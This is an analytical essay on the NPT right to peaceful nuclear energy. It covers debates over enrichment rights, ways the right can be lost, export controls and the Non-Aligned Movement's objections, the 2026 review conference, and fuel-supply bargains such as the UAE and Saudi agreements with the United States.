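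Later practice counts for more. Iran relies on the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences, in which the parties agreed that each country's choices on peaceful nuclear energy and its fuel-cycle policies should be respected. In 2013 its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said that the 2010 conference had defined the right to include fuel-cycle activities. The wording is weaker than he claimed, because respecting a choice falls short of recognising a right. The same sentence also protects each country's "international cooperation agreements", so a supplier can cite it when refusing to sell. Ford also doubts that any review document was meant as a binding interpretation. The parties have not improved on the 2010 text, because the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document (Flatoff and Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

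State practice is clearer than the written record. Sokolski lists Japan, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, the Netherlands and Germany as non-nuclear-weapon states that the United States and others allowed to make nuclear fuel. He regards this as a series of mistakes. But other parties accepted decades of inspected enrichment, and that is evidence of what the parties think the treaty permits, even if one government later regrets it.

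The drafting record supports the same conclusion. Attempts to write the fuel cycle into Article IV failed, which is evidence against a guaranteed right but does not amount to a ban. Ford quotes Burma's delegate, who thought that a promise not to make weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissionable material. According to Sokolski and Squassoni, the states that raised this problem were told that the negotiators would deal with it later, but the negotiators never did. If so, they knowingly left the question unresolved.

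Goodman's reading therefore fits the evidence best. The treaty leaves non-nuclear-weapon states free to enrich under safeguards, and nothing in it clearly obliges other states to accept a decision to do so. Joyner and Iran still have an argument, though a weak one, that other states must accept it.

### What "in conformity" requires

Article IV protects the right to develop nuclear energy "in conformity with articles I and II". Joyner reads "in conformity with" as "as limited by", so a country running a secret weapons workshop, which Article IV does not protect, would still have a right to its inspected power station. Ford objects that this reading gives the phrase no effect. He argues that states accepted compliance as a condition when they joined the treaty, so a violator cannot claim peaceful-use rights while it is in violation.

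Joyner's reading fits the grammar slightly better, because the phrase describes how states may develop nuclear energy and contains no penalty. Ford's reading makes more practical sense when the activities share people and equipment, since staff trained at an inspected enrichment plant can work at a hidden one.

The original condition in Article IV does not mention Article III, which covers inspections. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they referred to the right in conformity with Articles I, II "as well as III", and they included Article III again in 2000. Including it makes a violation much easier to show, because a state can breach Article III by failing to declare material, whatever its motive, while showing a breach of Article II requires evidence that the state was trying to make or acquire a weapon.

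Both sides are selective about these documents. Iran cites the 2000 text on fuel-cycle policies but says much less about the condition in it. Ford denies that review documents bind anyone, yet in 2005 he inserted "(as well as Article III)" into the condition. He could answer that states must obey Article III anyway, but that would not show that Article IV makes the right depend on obeying it.

The word "inalienable" does not rule out forfeiture. Joyner and Roscini (2015), in *Is There Any Room for the Doctrine of Fundamental Rights of States*, compare it with the "inherent right" of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Even that right applies only until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to keep the peace.

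### Four ways to lose it

A state could lose the right, or the use of it, by four routes that people often run together.

| Route | Who decides | What the state loses | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails the condition in Article IV | Each government for itself | The treaty's protection for its programme | Other governments accept that it complies again |
| Other parties suspend the treaty for material breach | All the other parties together, or in some cases one party alone | The provisions they suspend | They resume the treaty |
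| The IAEA acts under Article XII.C of its Statute | The IAEA's Board of Governors | Agency assistance, and material or equipment supplied through the agency | The Board restores assistance |
| The Security Council orders it to stop | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Whatever the order covers | A new decision, or an expiry date in the old one |

The NPT has no body to apply the condition in Article IV. Ford gave governments a list of warning signs, including undeclared facilities, front companies, systematic deception and a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes. These are sensible grounds for suspicion, but a rival government could find several of them in a programme it already disliked. Iran wants the parties to rule out any restriction based on "allegations of non-compliance", but does not propose who would decide whether a state has complied.

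Governments also cannot treat the lack of a clean report as proof of guilt, because not every state without one has cheated. Joyner pointed out in *The New Deal Between the P5+1 and Iran* (2013), on the blog Arms Control Law, that 119 of the 179 states with safeguards agreements lacked one in 2012.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows parties to suspend a treaty after a material breach. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties may then unanimously suspend the treaty, wholly or in part, and a specially affected party may suspend it in its own relations with the violator. If one breach radically changes every party's position, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself. Suppliers have had good reason to prefer other remedies, because suspension is dangerous for the NPT. A frightened neighbour could use it to escape its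 own promise not to build weapons, and accused states can invoke it too. Iran describes interference with its programme as a material breach, and Ford complained that Joyner's 2011 book implied that slow disarmament might release the non-nuclear-weapon states from their obligations.

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute is narrower, and does not make an enrichment plant that a state built itself illegal. Inspectors report non-compliance, and the Board calls on the state to correct it and informs the Security Council. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board may curtail assistance and demand the return of supplied items. The IAEA can also suspend a member's privileges.

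Only the Security Council can issue a binding order for a state to close such a plant. Its authority comes from the UN Charter, and Goodman notes that the NPT did not reduce it. Joyner partly disagrees, arguing that international organisations, like states, must respect the right, so an order to stop enriching, such as the one the Council gave Iran in 2006, is void. Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over obligations under other agreements, but Joyner replies that it does not mention rights.

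His argument depends on the right's legal rank. In 2013 he treated the duty to respect it as *jus cogens*, one of the few rules that no treaty can override. In *Fundamental State Rights* he treats it as ordinary law, equal in rank to other obligations. That seems more realistic, but it greatly weakens the case against the Council. UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and states can normally give up by treaty what ordinary law allows them to do.

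### Iraq, North Korea, Libya and South Korea

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a large secret enrichment programme. Iraq was an NPT party with inspected facilities, so this was about as clear a violation as the treaty has seen. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance, but the UN Security Council imposed the serious penalty. Resolution 687 barred Iraq from acquiring material usable in nuclear weapons, and in August 1991 Resolution 707 ordered it to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The halt extended to peaceful activities unrelated to the weapons programme. The Council did not need to decide whether Article IV still applied, because its orders were binding in either case.

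North Korea's case shows how little the routes achieve against a state that will not co-operate. After inspectors found evidence of undeclared plutonium work, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, then suspended the announcement just before it took effect, as Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board cut off non-medical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency within days. That autumn the United States promised it two power reactors in exchange for a freeze and eventual inspections. A suspected violator was thus offered more peaceful technology than most compliant states could expect. In 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of secret enrichment, and it completed its withdrawal in January 2003.

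Article IV covers only "Parties to the Treaty", so North Korea has no right under it left to lose if its withdrawal was valid. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, thinks it was, because Article X lets each state judge its own reasons, subject only to good faith. Two of the treaty's negotiators, George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, considered North Korea's reasons inadequate. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in its *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), still counts North Korea among 191 parties and describes its withdrawal as legally contested. The dispute lost most of its practical importance in October 2006, when the Security Council responded to North Korea's first nuclear test by ordering it to abandon its weapons and existing nuclear programmes. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* argues that the UN Charter also gives the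 Council this power when a withdrawal threatens peace.

Libya gave up its enrichment equipment voluntarily. In December 2003 it admitted to a secret programme that included centrifuge equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, and it let American and British experts remove the equipment. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance, but it praised Libya's co-operation and reported the matter to the Council for information only. The Council imposed no nuclear penalty, and no one ruled that Libya had lost a right. By 2007 Libya was signing a civil nuclear agreement with France.

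South Korea disclosed in August 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the IAEA. They had made only about 0.2 grams, though some of it reached 77% uranium-235. Other scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but noted the small quantities and made no formal finding of non-compliance, and South Korea's large civilian nuclear programme continued.

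Libya had been buying equipment for a full centrifuge plant and had acquired weapon design documents, and South Korea's experiments were tiny by comparison. The South Korean alliance with the United States may therefore not explain this. But on a strict reading of the condition that includes Article III, South Korea had also failed it. No government seriously argued that its power stations had lost the protection of Article IV, which suggests that states do not treat forfeiture as automatic, even if they say otherwise in speeches.

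### Whether the right comes back

The NPT has no procedure for taking away the right or restoring it. On Joyner's reading, a violator never loses its right to inspected activities, while on Ford's it presumably regains the right by complying again. Goodman's presumption of peaceful use probably best describes what happens in practice, because inspectors can rebuild confidence gradually. They did so in South Korea, where the IAEA had concluded by 2008 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

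Complying with a Council order may not be enough to get it lifted. Under Resolution 707, the ban on Iraq would last until the Council determined that Iraq had complied with the Council's resolutions and the IAEA determined that Iraq had complied with its safeguards agreement. By the late 1990s the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapon material. The Council lifted the ban only in December 2010, after an invasion, a change of government and an Iraqi commitment to wider inspections. Any permanent member could have vetoed that decision, so a state under such a ban needs the consent of governments that may have other reasons to refuse.

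In a 2013 interim agreement, the powers negotiating with Iran accepted that a state could fully regain its standing. They would treat Iran's nuclear programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state once Iran had carried out a final settlement. Joyner took this as implicit acceptance of enrichment, though Iran had failed to get the text to recognise the right explicitly.

North Korea's negotiators also wanted acknowledgement of the right. In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea asserted a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the other five governments, including the United States, expressed their respect and agreed to discuss a power reactor "at an appropriate time". The United States said this meant after North Korea had disarmed and returned to compliance, but North Korea said the next day that it meant before. The two governments still disagreed about the order when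 North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

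## Nuclear export controls and the Non-Aligned Movement's objection

The negotiators of 1968 left suppliers free to choose what they sold and to whom, provided that their nuclear exports came under IAEA inspection. Within a decade the main suppliers were coordinating those choices, and developing countries have complained about it at NPT meetings ever since. They want access to the technology, and they object to rules written by a group that most of them cannot join.

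### From the trigger list to the 2011 criteria

Article III requires inspection when a party exports equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material, but does not list that equipment. In 1971 some exporting states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. They published it in 1974, and it became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards.

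India's nuclear test that May persuaded suppliers that a list was not enough. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, after promising both countries that its purposes were peaceful. Other sales were also causing alarm. France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology. Article III did not prohibit any of these deals, because inspectors would have had access to the plants.

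Seven suppliers met in London in 1975. A larger group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), agreed on its first guidelines in 1977 and has tightened them several times.

| Date | What suppliers agreed | How it compares with Article III |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 (Zangger Committee) | To export listed items only under IAEA safeguards | Interprets the article without adding to it |
| 1977 (NSG) | To show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and to require physical protection | Treats some technology as sensitive even when inspectors can visit it |
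| 1992 (NSG) | To require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, and to control dual-use goods | The article requires inspection only of the material connected with the export, and does not cover dual-use goods |
| 2011 (NSG) | To sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to buyers that meet set criteria | The article has no such criteria |

The 1992 changes followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which had relied heavily on ordinary industrial equipment. The safeguards condition imposed no new obligation on non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, because they had already accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. But under the dual-use controls, they could now need a licence to import a machine tool or a vacuum pump.

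Under the 2011 criteria, a buyer of enrichment technology must belong to the NPT, comply fully with it, and not face an unresolved IAEA finding that it broke its safeguards agreement. It needs both an ordinary safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, although for now a regional inspection system can substitute for the protocol, which suits Argentina and Brazil. It must also run its own export controls and give the supplier assurances about use, security and resale.

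Even when a buyer meets every condition, suppliers are to avoid transferring design and manufacturing knowledge as far as practicable, and to deliver the plant on terms that prevent copying, an arrangement known as a "black box". The buyer also needs the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20%. A compliant state might therefore be able to use a centrifuge plant but not build another. These rules are looser than Ford's 2005 proposal, but suppliers can still refuse a buyer that meets the conditions.

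The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding. Each of the group's 48 governments applies them through its own licensing law, and the group decides by consensus.

### The Non-Aligned case

The Non-Aligned Movement argues its position in working papers, such as *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2025), and in agreed statements that one member reads out for the rest. It starts from Article III, arguing that a state that has accepted comprehensive safeguards has already given the assurance the treaty requires. The movement therefore told the 2026 conference's committee on safeguards that any further restriction on transfers to such a state is "inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Treaty".

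The movement also rejects the category of "sensitive" technology. According to Goodman, developing countries argue that the NPT does not distinguish between sensitive and other nuclear technologies. They are right about the text, but the lack of a distinction does not make the "fullest possible exchange" a duty to sell either kind.

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) also argues that energy policy is for each state to decide and that any decision on multinational fuel-cycle arrangements needs consensus, which would give every party a veto. It urges caution about guarantees of fuel supply. It adds that the spread of small modular reactors, a newer type of compact power plant, should not create "new benchmarks" that put developing countries at a disadvantage.

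The complaint about "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" is about who sets the rules. The movement and the NSG overlap, since South Africa belongs to both, but most NPT parties have no vote on the guidelines that determine what they can buy.

The movement supports some export controls. It wants a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty that have not put all their facilities under safeguards, and it accuses some nuclear-weapon states of having helped such states. A good example is the NSG's 2008 decision to exempt India from the rule it had adopted in 1992. NSG members may now sell reactors and fuel to India, which never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, a treaty member that has never tried to build a weapon can fail the 2011 criteria just by declining an additional protocol, which the IAEA treats as voluntary. This unequal treatment is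 the movement's strongest point, and it does not depend on any particular reading of Article IV.

### The suppliers' reply

Suppliers treat Article III as a minimum. The NPT does not bar governments from adding conditions, and Goodman points out that most NSG members also require a formal agreement between governments before they co-operate. The drafting history supports the suppliers' position, since the United States kept its discretion over exports in 1968.

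They also argue that controls increase trade, because a supplier will sell more readily if it trusts the buyer not to misuse the goods. Some of this is surely true. A buyer's conduct can end trade, as it did when Canada stopped nuclear co-operation with India after the 1974 test. But the argument is much stronger for reactors than for enrichment plants, because the guidelines are meant to reduce sales of enrichment plants.

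The suppliers have a weaker answer to the complaint about who decides. They can say that 191 parties working by consensus would never agree on a control list. That is probably right, but it is a reason for having a small group and does not give the other parties a say in what it decides.

### What the review conferences agreed up to 2010

The parties have twice agreed on wording that both sides of the dispute could accept. In 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely, they agreed that new supply arrangements should require full safeguards in the buying country. This endorsed the NSG's 1992 rule without naming the group. They also called for more transparency in export controls, through dialogue among all interested parties.

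The 2010 action plan went further in supporting both sides. It encouraged states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" when they designed their own controls, which suppliers could take to mean the NSG's. It also called for parties to make nuclear transfers easier and to eliminate "undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty". Because nobody defined an undue constraint, suppliers can read the phrase as covering none of their controls and the movement can read it as covering nearly all of them.

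### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. On the first day, the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) restated the movement's claim to the full fuel cycle and urged states with advanced technology to give more help. A week later Indonesia, speaking for the movement, asked the conference to reject "any restrictions" on the exchange of equipment, materials or information for peaceful uses. Read literally, this would rule out even the treaty's own safeguards condition, which the movement accepts elsewhere.

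The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early. Most states welcomed its paragraphs on wider access to peaceful uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. An automatic transcript of the debate that followed, the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), records a sharp division over export controls:

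- Norway wanted the draft to stop implying that controls are a barrier to peaceful use. Japan called them essential to prevent proliferation and useful for building trust.
- Canada objected to a call to eliminate "undue constraints", although the parties had agreed to those words in 2010.
- Britain said that the treaty confers no standalone right to enrichment or reprocessing, and wanted the final document to reflect this.
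- China supported developing countries' call to end excessive and discriminatory controls, although it has belonged to the NSG since 2004.
- Iran rejected any condition on peaceful use and said that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment, so that enriching to 60% is not in itself unlawful.

Cameroon made the most far-reaching proposal. One amendment would have required a justification under the treaty for any national or multilateral measure that limited the right, with periodic review by the parties. A second would have affirmed that no arrangement outside the treaty could diminish the rights of non-nuclear-weapon states. Together, the amendments would have made the NSG accountable to all the treaty's parties. The proposal addressed who decides whether a restriction is justified, which the movement's general rejection of restrictions leaves unclear.

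Some suppliers spoke freely of rights while defending their export controls. Norway called the right to access nuclear technology central to the treaty, and Australia later affirmed that all states have a right of access to nuclear science. Neither meant that it was obliged to sell centrifuges to anyone. They seem to have meant access in general, on conditions that the supplier sets. Developing countries use the same words to claim a much stronger right.

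In March Goodman had predicted that only text quoting or referring to the treaty without elaboration could win consensus on this subject. By the second revision, one paragraph of the preamble repeated the first paragraph of Article IV. A United Nations transcript of 18 May shows that delegates argued even over this. Australia, Japan and Britain wanted the right to be exercised in conformity with the whole treaty, not only Articles I and II. Japan recalled that the parties had already widened the formula in 1995 and had added Article IV to it in 2010. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, replied that the paragraph was the exact text of the treaty and that the additions gave an impression of "conditionality". Brazil, Russia and Iran also resisted the additions. The Netherlands remarked that if delegates could only repeat the treaty, they would have finished in the first week.

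Each camp was divided. Cameroon and Cuba, both members of the movement, preferred a version that mentioned Articles III and IV. Germany, a supplier, accepted that a paragraph about Article IV should keep the article's wording.

Viet then shortened the text. According to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the third revision had 7 preambular and 45 operative paragraphs, down from 19 and 93. The last draft was eight pages long and still had a section on peaceful uses. Viet had removed paragraphs on North Korea and on the nuclear-sharing arrangements under which American weapons are based in allied countries, and had weakened much of the language on disarmament.

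One paragraph was still in brackets, which usually means that delegations have not agreed on it. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), it expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements, called for a prompt return to compliance, and ended by emphasising that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on the reference to Iran. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities.

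On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and that he would not put the document to a decision, so no delegation had to block it openly. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the American representative said his government had been ready to join the final draft, so the United States could evidently accept its wording on peaceful uses. The next review conference is in 2031, so "undue constraints" will probably stay undefined until at least then.

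### Whether controls reduce peaceful use

The suppliers' preferred evidence is the growth of nuclear assistance. Goodman reports that IAEA spending on it rose 62-fold, from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Most of that increase reflects higher prices, a larger world population and more member states. After adjusting for those three factors, he calculates that assistance grew by about 50%, or less than 1% a year. Over the same period, the number of countries with nuclear power rose from six to 31.

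These figures make it hard to argue that export controls have stifled peaceful use in general, but they are much weaker evidence about the technology in dispute. The agency's assistance goes largely to uses such as radiotherapy, farming and pest control, which the NSG has little reason to restrict. A country can receive plenty of this help even if every supplier refuses to sell it centrifuges. The figures also do not show how much nuclear trade there would have been without the guidelines.

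Refused sales would provide better evidence, but it is hard to collect because NSG members share refusal notices confidentially and a company that expects a refusal may never apply for a licence. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (2025), by Giovanna Maletta, Mark Bromley and Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines the role and impact of export controls. Goodman cites this study when he describes the developing countries' complaint, but he cites only his own earlier article when he adds that there is little empirical evidence for it. He may well be right, but the lack of evidence counts for less against the complaint because the refusal notices are confidential.

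In at least one case, pressure on a supplier clearly denied an NPT party a plant it wanted. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up its French reprocessing plant early the next year under American pressure, even though the plant would have been under inspection. South Korea was also running a secret weapons programme at the time, so the refusal that best fits the movement's complaint also supports the suppliers' policy.

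### Whether peaceful assistance spreads weapons

Suppliers have little reason to restrict civilian nuclear help unless it contributes to the spread of weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether it does in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear co-operation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year and found that those with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a weapon, particularly if they were also involved in military disputes. From 1955 to 2000, no country began a weapons programme without first receiving civilian help. Fuhrmann argues that assistance trains scientists and makes a bomb look cheaper, so leaders who later face a threat are more tempted to build one.

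Christoph Bluth and three other critics replied in the same journal in 2010. The result for 1955 to 2000 is less striking than it sounds, because civilian agreements became so common that almost any country starting a weapons programme would have had one, and most countries with agreements never started a programme. Agreements are also a rough measure of assistance, since some led to a reactor and others to very little. The hardest problem is that causation may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian agreements, and would then look in the data as if assistance had tempted it. Fuhrmann's case studies, which include India, make it plausible that assistance tempts governments to seek weapons, but they cannot show how often this happens.

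In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow separated the IAEA's nuclear fuel-cycle assistance from its other projects and found that states receiving fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the agency, which offers such help partly as a reward for renouncing weapons. Again, it is uncertain whether the assistance caused the pursuit of weapons, because governments request their own projects, and one with military plans would probably ask for fuel-cycle training. The finding is useful to export officials either way, since such a request would be a warning sign even if the training did no harm.

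Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers the most dangerous kind of nuclear help: weapon designs, large amounts of bomb material, and assistance with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. There are few such cases, and some suppliers meant to help the recipient build a weapon, so the cases are weak evidence about commercial sales under inspection.

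In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller used data from 1954 to 2000 and found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that these programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they also have political effects that make proliferation less likely. They attract foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect, and they often depend on imported fuel and parts, which makes countries more vulnerable to sanctions.

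Miller studied nuclear power programmes, while Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements. A country can sign an agreement for a research reactor, as India did with Canada, without having a power programme, and that reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb. The two studies together suggest that ordinary power reactors carry a fairly low risk of proliferation and that help with the fuel cycle carries a higher one. The NSG draws roughly this line between sensitive and other technology, and the Non-Aligned Movement rejects it. The evidence for the distinction is modest. Only a couple of dozen countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a few doubtful classifications can change a result, and Mark Bell found in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) that many of the factors in this literature do little to predict which states will pursue them.

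Miller's finding also does not show that suppliers could safely drop their controls. Suppliers were already demanding inspections and limiting sales of enrichment technology for most of the years he studied, and those limits helped create the dependence on imports that he thinks restrains governments.

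## Fuel guarantees in exchange for not enriching

If dependence on imported fuel restrains governments, as Miller thinks, suppliers have a reason to make imports so reliable that few countries want their own enrichment plants. Since 2004, they have tried to do this by offering fuel, reactors or both to states that agree not to enrich. Governments have welcomed fuel guarantees, but very few have signed a binding promise not to enrich in return. Proposals to share the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits on compute follow the same approach.

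### President Bush's proposal of 2004

In February 2004, a week after A.Q. Khan confessed on Pakistani television to selling nuclear technology abroad, President George W. Bush proposed that the leading nuclear exporters guarantee affordable reactor fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also wanted NSG members to stop selling equipment for either process to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant.

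Goodman recalls that some states suspected an attempt to deprive them of their right to fuel-cycle technology. They had grounds for this, because the proposal combined a fuel guarantee with a ban on equipment sales that would have applied even to states that turned the guarantee down.

The exchange would also have divided the non-nuclear-weapon states. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands already had enrichment plants and could have kept them, while countries that had never built one would have had to give up the option permanently. Many governments already resented the NPT's division between states with and without nuclear weapons, and this would have added another.

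The guarantee also offered countries little in return for not enriching, because most of those with reactors could already buy fuel on a working market. The governments offering it were the ones most likely to cut off a customer in a political quarrel. Canada, a large uranium producer, had a commercial reason to keep the option of enriching what it mined. In June 2004 the G8 countries agreed only to a one-year pause in new transfers of the technology, which they renewed several times before the NSG agreed on its criteria in 2011.

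In 2006, six supplier governments, including the United States and Russia, offered backup fuel supplies to states that had chosen not to enrich, without asking them to renounce enrichment permanently. Developing countries still objected that eligibility depended on not exercising a right.

### The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank, which its Board of Governors approved in December 2010, has no such condition. The bank is a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the agency owns and keeps at a metallurgical plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen. A large power reactor uses 20 tonnes a year, so a full reserve would supply one reactor for about four and a half years.

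The project began with a pledge of $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. The United States gave almost $50 million and the European Union up to €25 million. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave $10 million each, and Norway gave $5 million. Kazakhstan added $400,000 and covers the storage costs. The French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered the uranium in late 2019.

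A state can buy from the bank if it meets three conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply of enriched uranium for a power reactor, and it cannot get any on the market, from another government or by other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the Board is not considering any safeguards problem in the country.

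The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to refill the bank. The bank therefore offers security of supply but no subsidy. It supplies uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, so the buyer still needs a manufacturer to turn it into fuel for its particular reactor. The bank is little help if that manufacturer refuses to deliver.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative originally intended the fuel bank for countries that had chosen to rely on foreign fuel and had no enrichment plants. The Board dropped this restriction in its 2010 decision. Member states keep all their rights, including the right to establish or expand their own fuel production, and need not give up a national fuel cycle to be eligible. Twenty-eight Board members voted in favour and none against, with six abstaining, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. The clause on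 rights helped to make the bank acceptable, but it also means that states can use the bank without promising not to enrich.

No state is known to have bought uranium from the bank, though the reserve may reassure buyers even if they never use it. But there is no clear case of a state dropping plans for enrichment because the bank exists. The bank removes one legitimate reason for wanting an enrichment plant, the fear that fuel supplies will be cut off for political reasons, but leaves others, such as commercial ambition, prestige and the wish to be close to having a weapon. It also excludes states with an open safeguards dispute, which are among the most likely to have their supplies cut off and whose enrichment most worries other governments.

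### The United Arab Emirates' binding promise

The UAE did make a binding promise not to enrich. In a 2008 policy paper, two years before the Board approved the fuel bank, it announced that it would renounce enrichment and reprocessing and buy its fuel abroad. It made this policy legally binding in a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after the section of the American Atomic Energy Act that sets the conditions for major nuclear co-operation. An earlier text lacked the ban, and the two governments added it as Article 7 before signing the final version on 21 May 2009.

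Article 7 of the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) bars the UAE from enriching or reprocessing within its territory and from possessing any "sensitive nuclear facility", a term that also covers plants for making heavy water or plutonium fuel. In his accompanying message to Congress, President Obama called this the first obligation of its kind in an American nuclear co-operation agreement. The UAE also had to bring an additional protocol into force before the United States would license exports.

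In return, the UAE became eligible for American reactors, components and low-enriched fuel for 30 years. The United States promised to "endeavor" to take "necessary and feasible" steps to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. This commits it only to try, which is less than the assured deliveries Italy wanted in 1968. The agreement also limits how much fuel the UAE may hold. In a more practical concession, the two governments must consider the UAE's "voluntary decision" not to make its own fuel when they set that limit. The UAE may also send spent fuel covered by the agreement to France or Britain for reprocessing, but it needs American consent to get the plutonium back.

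The bargain has worked well for the UAE. In December 2009, days after the agreement took effect, the UAE chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah. The Korean design used American technology, so the project needed the agreement even though an American company did not win the contract. In 2012 the UAE signed fuel contracts with six suppliers from several countries, protecting itself mainly by spreading its purchases so that it did not have to rely on Washington's promise.

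Article 12 preserves both countries' "inalienable right" in almost the words of the NPT, but adds the safeguards required by Article III to the usual condition. The UAE can keep this right while promising not to use it. It owes that promise only to the United States, and other NPT parties cannot enforce it. The Arms Control Association reported that critics at the time complained that the restriction did not bind other suppliers such as France. They were correct that France could sell the UAE an enrichment plant without breaking any promise, but the UAE would violate Article 7 by accepting one from any supplier.

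### How the UAE can seek better terms

The United States also confirmed that its terms for the UAE would be no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East in a peaceful nuclear co-operation agreement. The clause is modelled on a 1981 American agreement with Egypt. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask the United States for the details, and then for consultations on amending its own agreement to restore equality.

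The clause would require the United States to consult the UAE, but it does not cancel Article 7 automatically, and the agreement can be amended only if both sides consent. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran accepted Iranian enrichment but did not trigger the clause, because it was not an American co-operation agreement. Even so, Ed Royce, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had told him that year that the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise. The UAE did not formally change its position.

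Obama suggested the agreement could be a model for the region, and American officials and legislators came to call its terms the "gold standard". Few partner countries wanted those terms. Taiwan accepted a similar ban, but Jordan refused to give up enrichment, and its talks with the United States stalled.

### The Saudi agreement at the end of 2026

Saudi Arabia resisted giving up enrichment for more than a decade. Its energy minister said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted the "full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. In 2023 he said it planned to make fuel for export as well as its own use. The commercial case is doubtful, since a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described Saudi uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

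The two governments signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, has analysed the text and the accompanying documents. They differ sharply from the UAE's terms:

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Banned | Allowed for uranium under the agreement if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study |
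| Enrichment level | Not applicable | 5% at first, and up to 20% after a further study |
| American enrichment technology | Transfer excluded | The governments will consult about a transfer after the study |
| Additional protocol | Required before American exports | Not required |

The agreement does not give Saudi Arabia an immediate right to enrich. The United States can still refuse consent after the study, and it will not share certain data, such as centrifuge designs. One option is a plant that Americans would build and run, with no direct access for Saudi staff. Even so, the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Allowing enrichment to 20% would also be a large concession, because most of the work of reaching weapon grade is already done at that level.

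An American refusal might only delay Saudi enrichment. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another partner after ten years if the study does not support a plant. The published text does not include this term, which may be in one of two confidential side letters.

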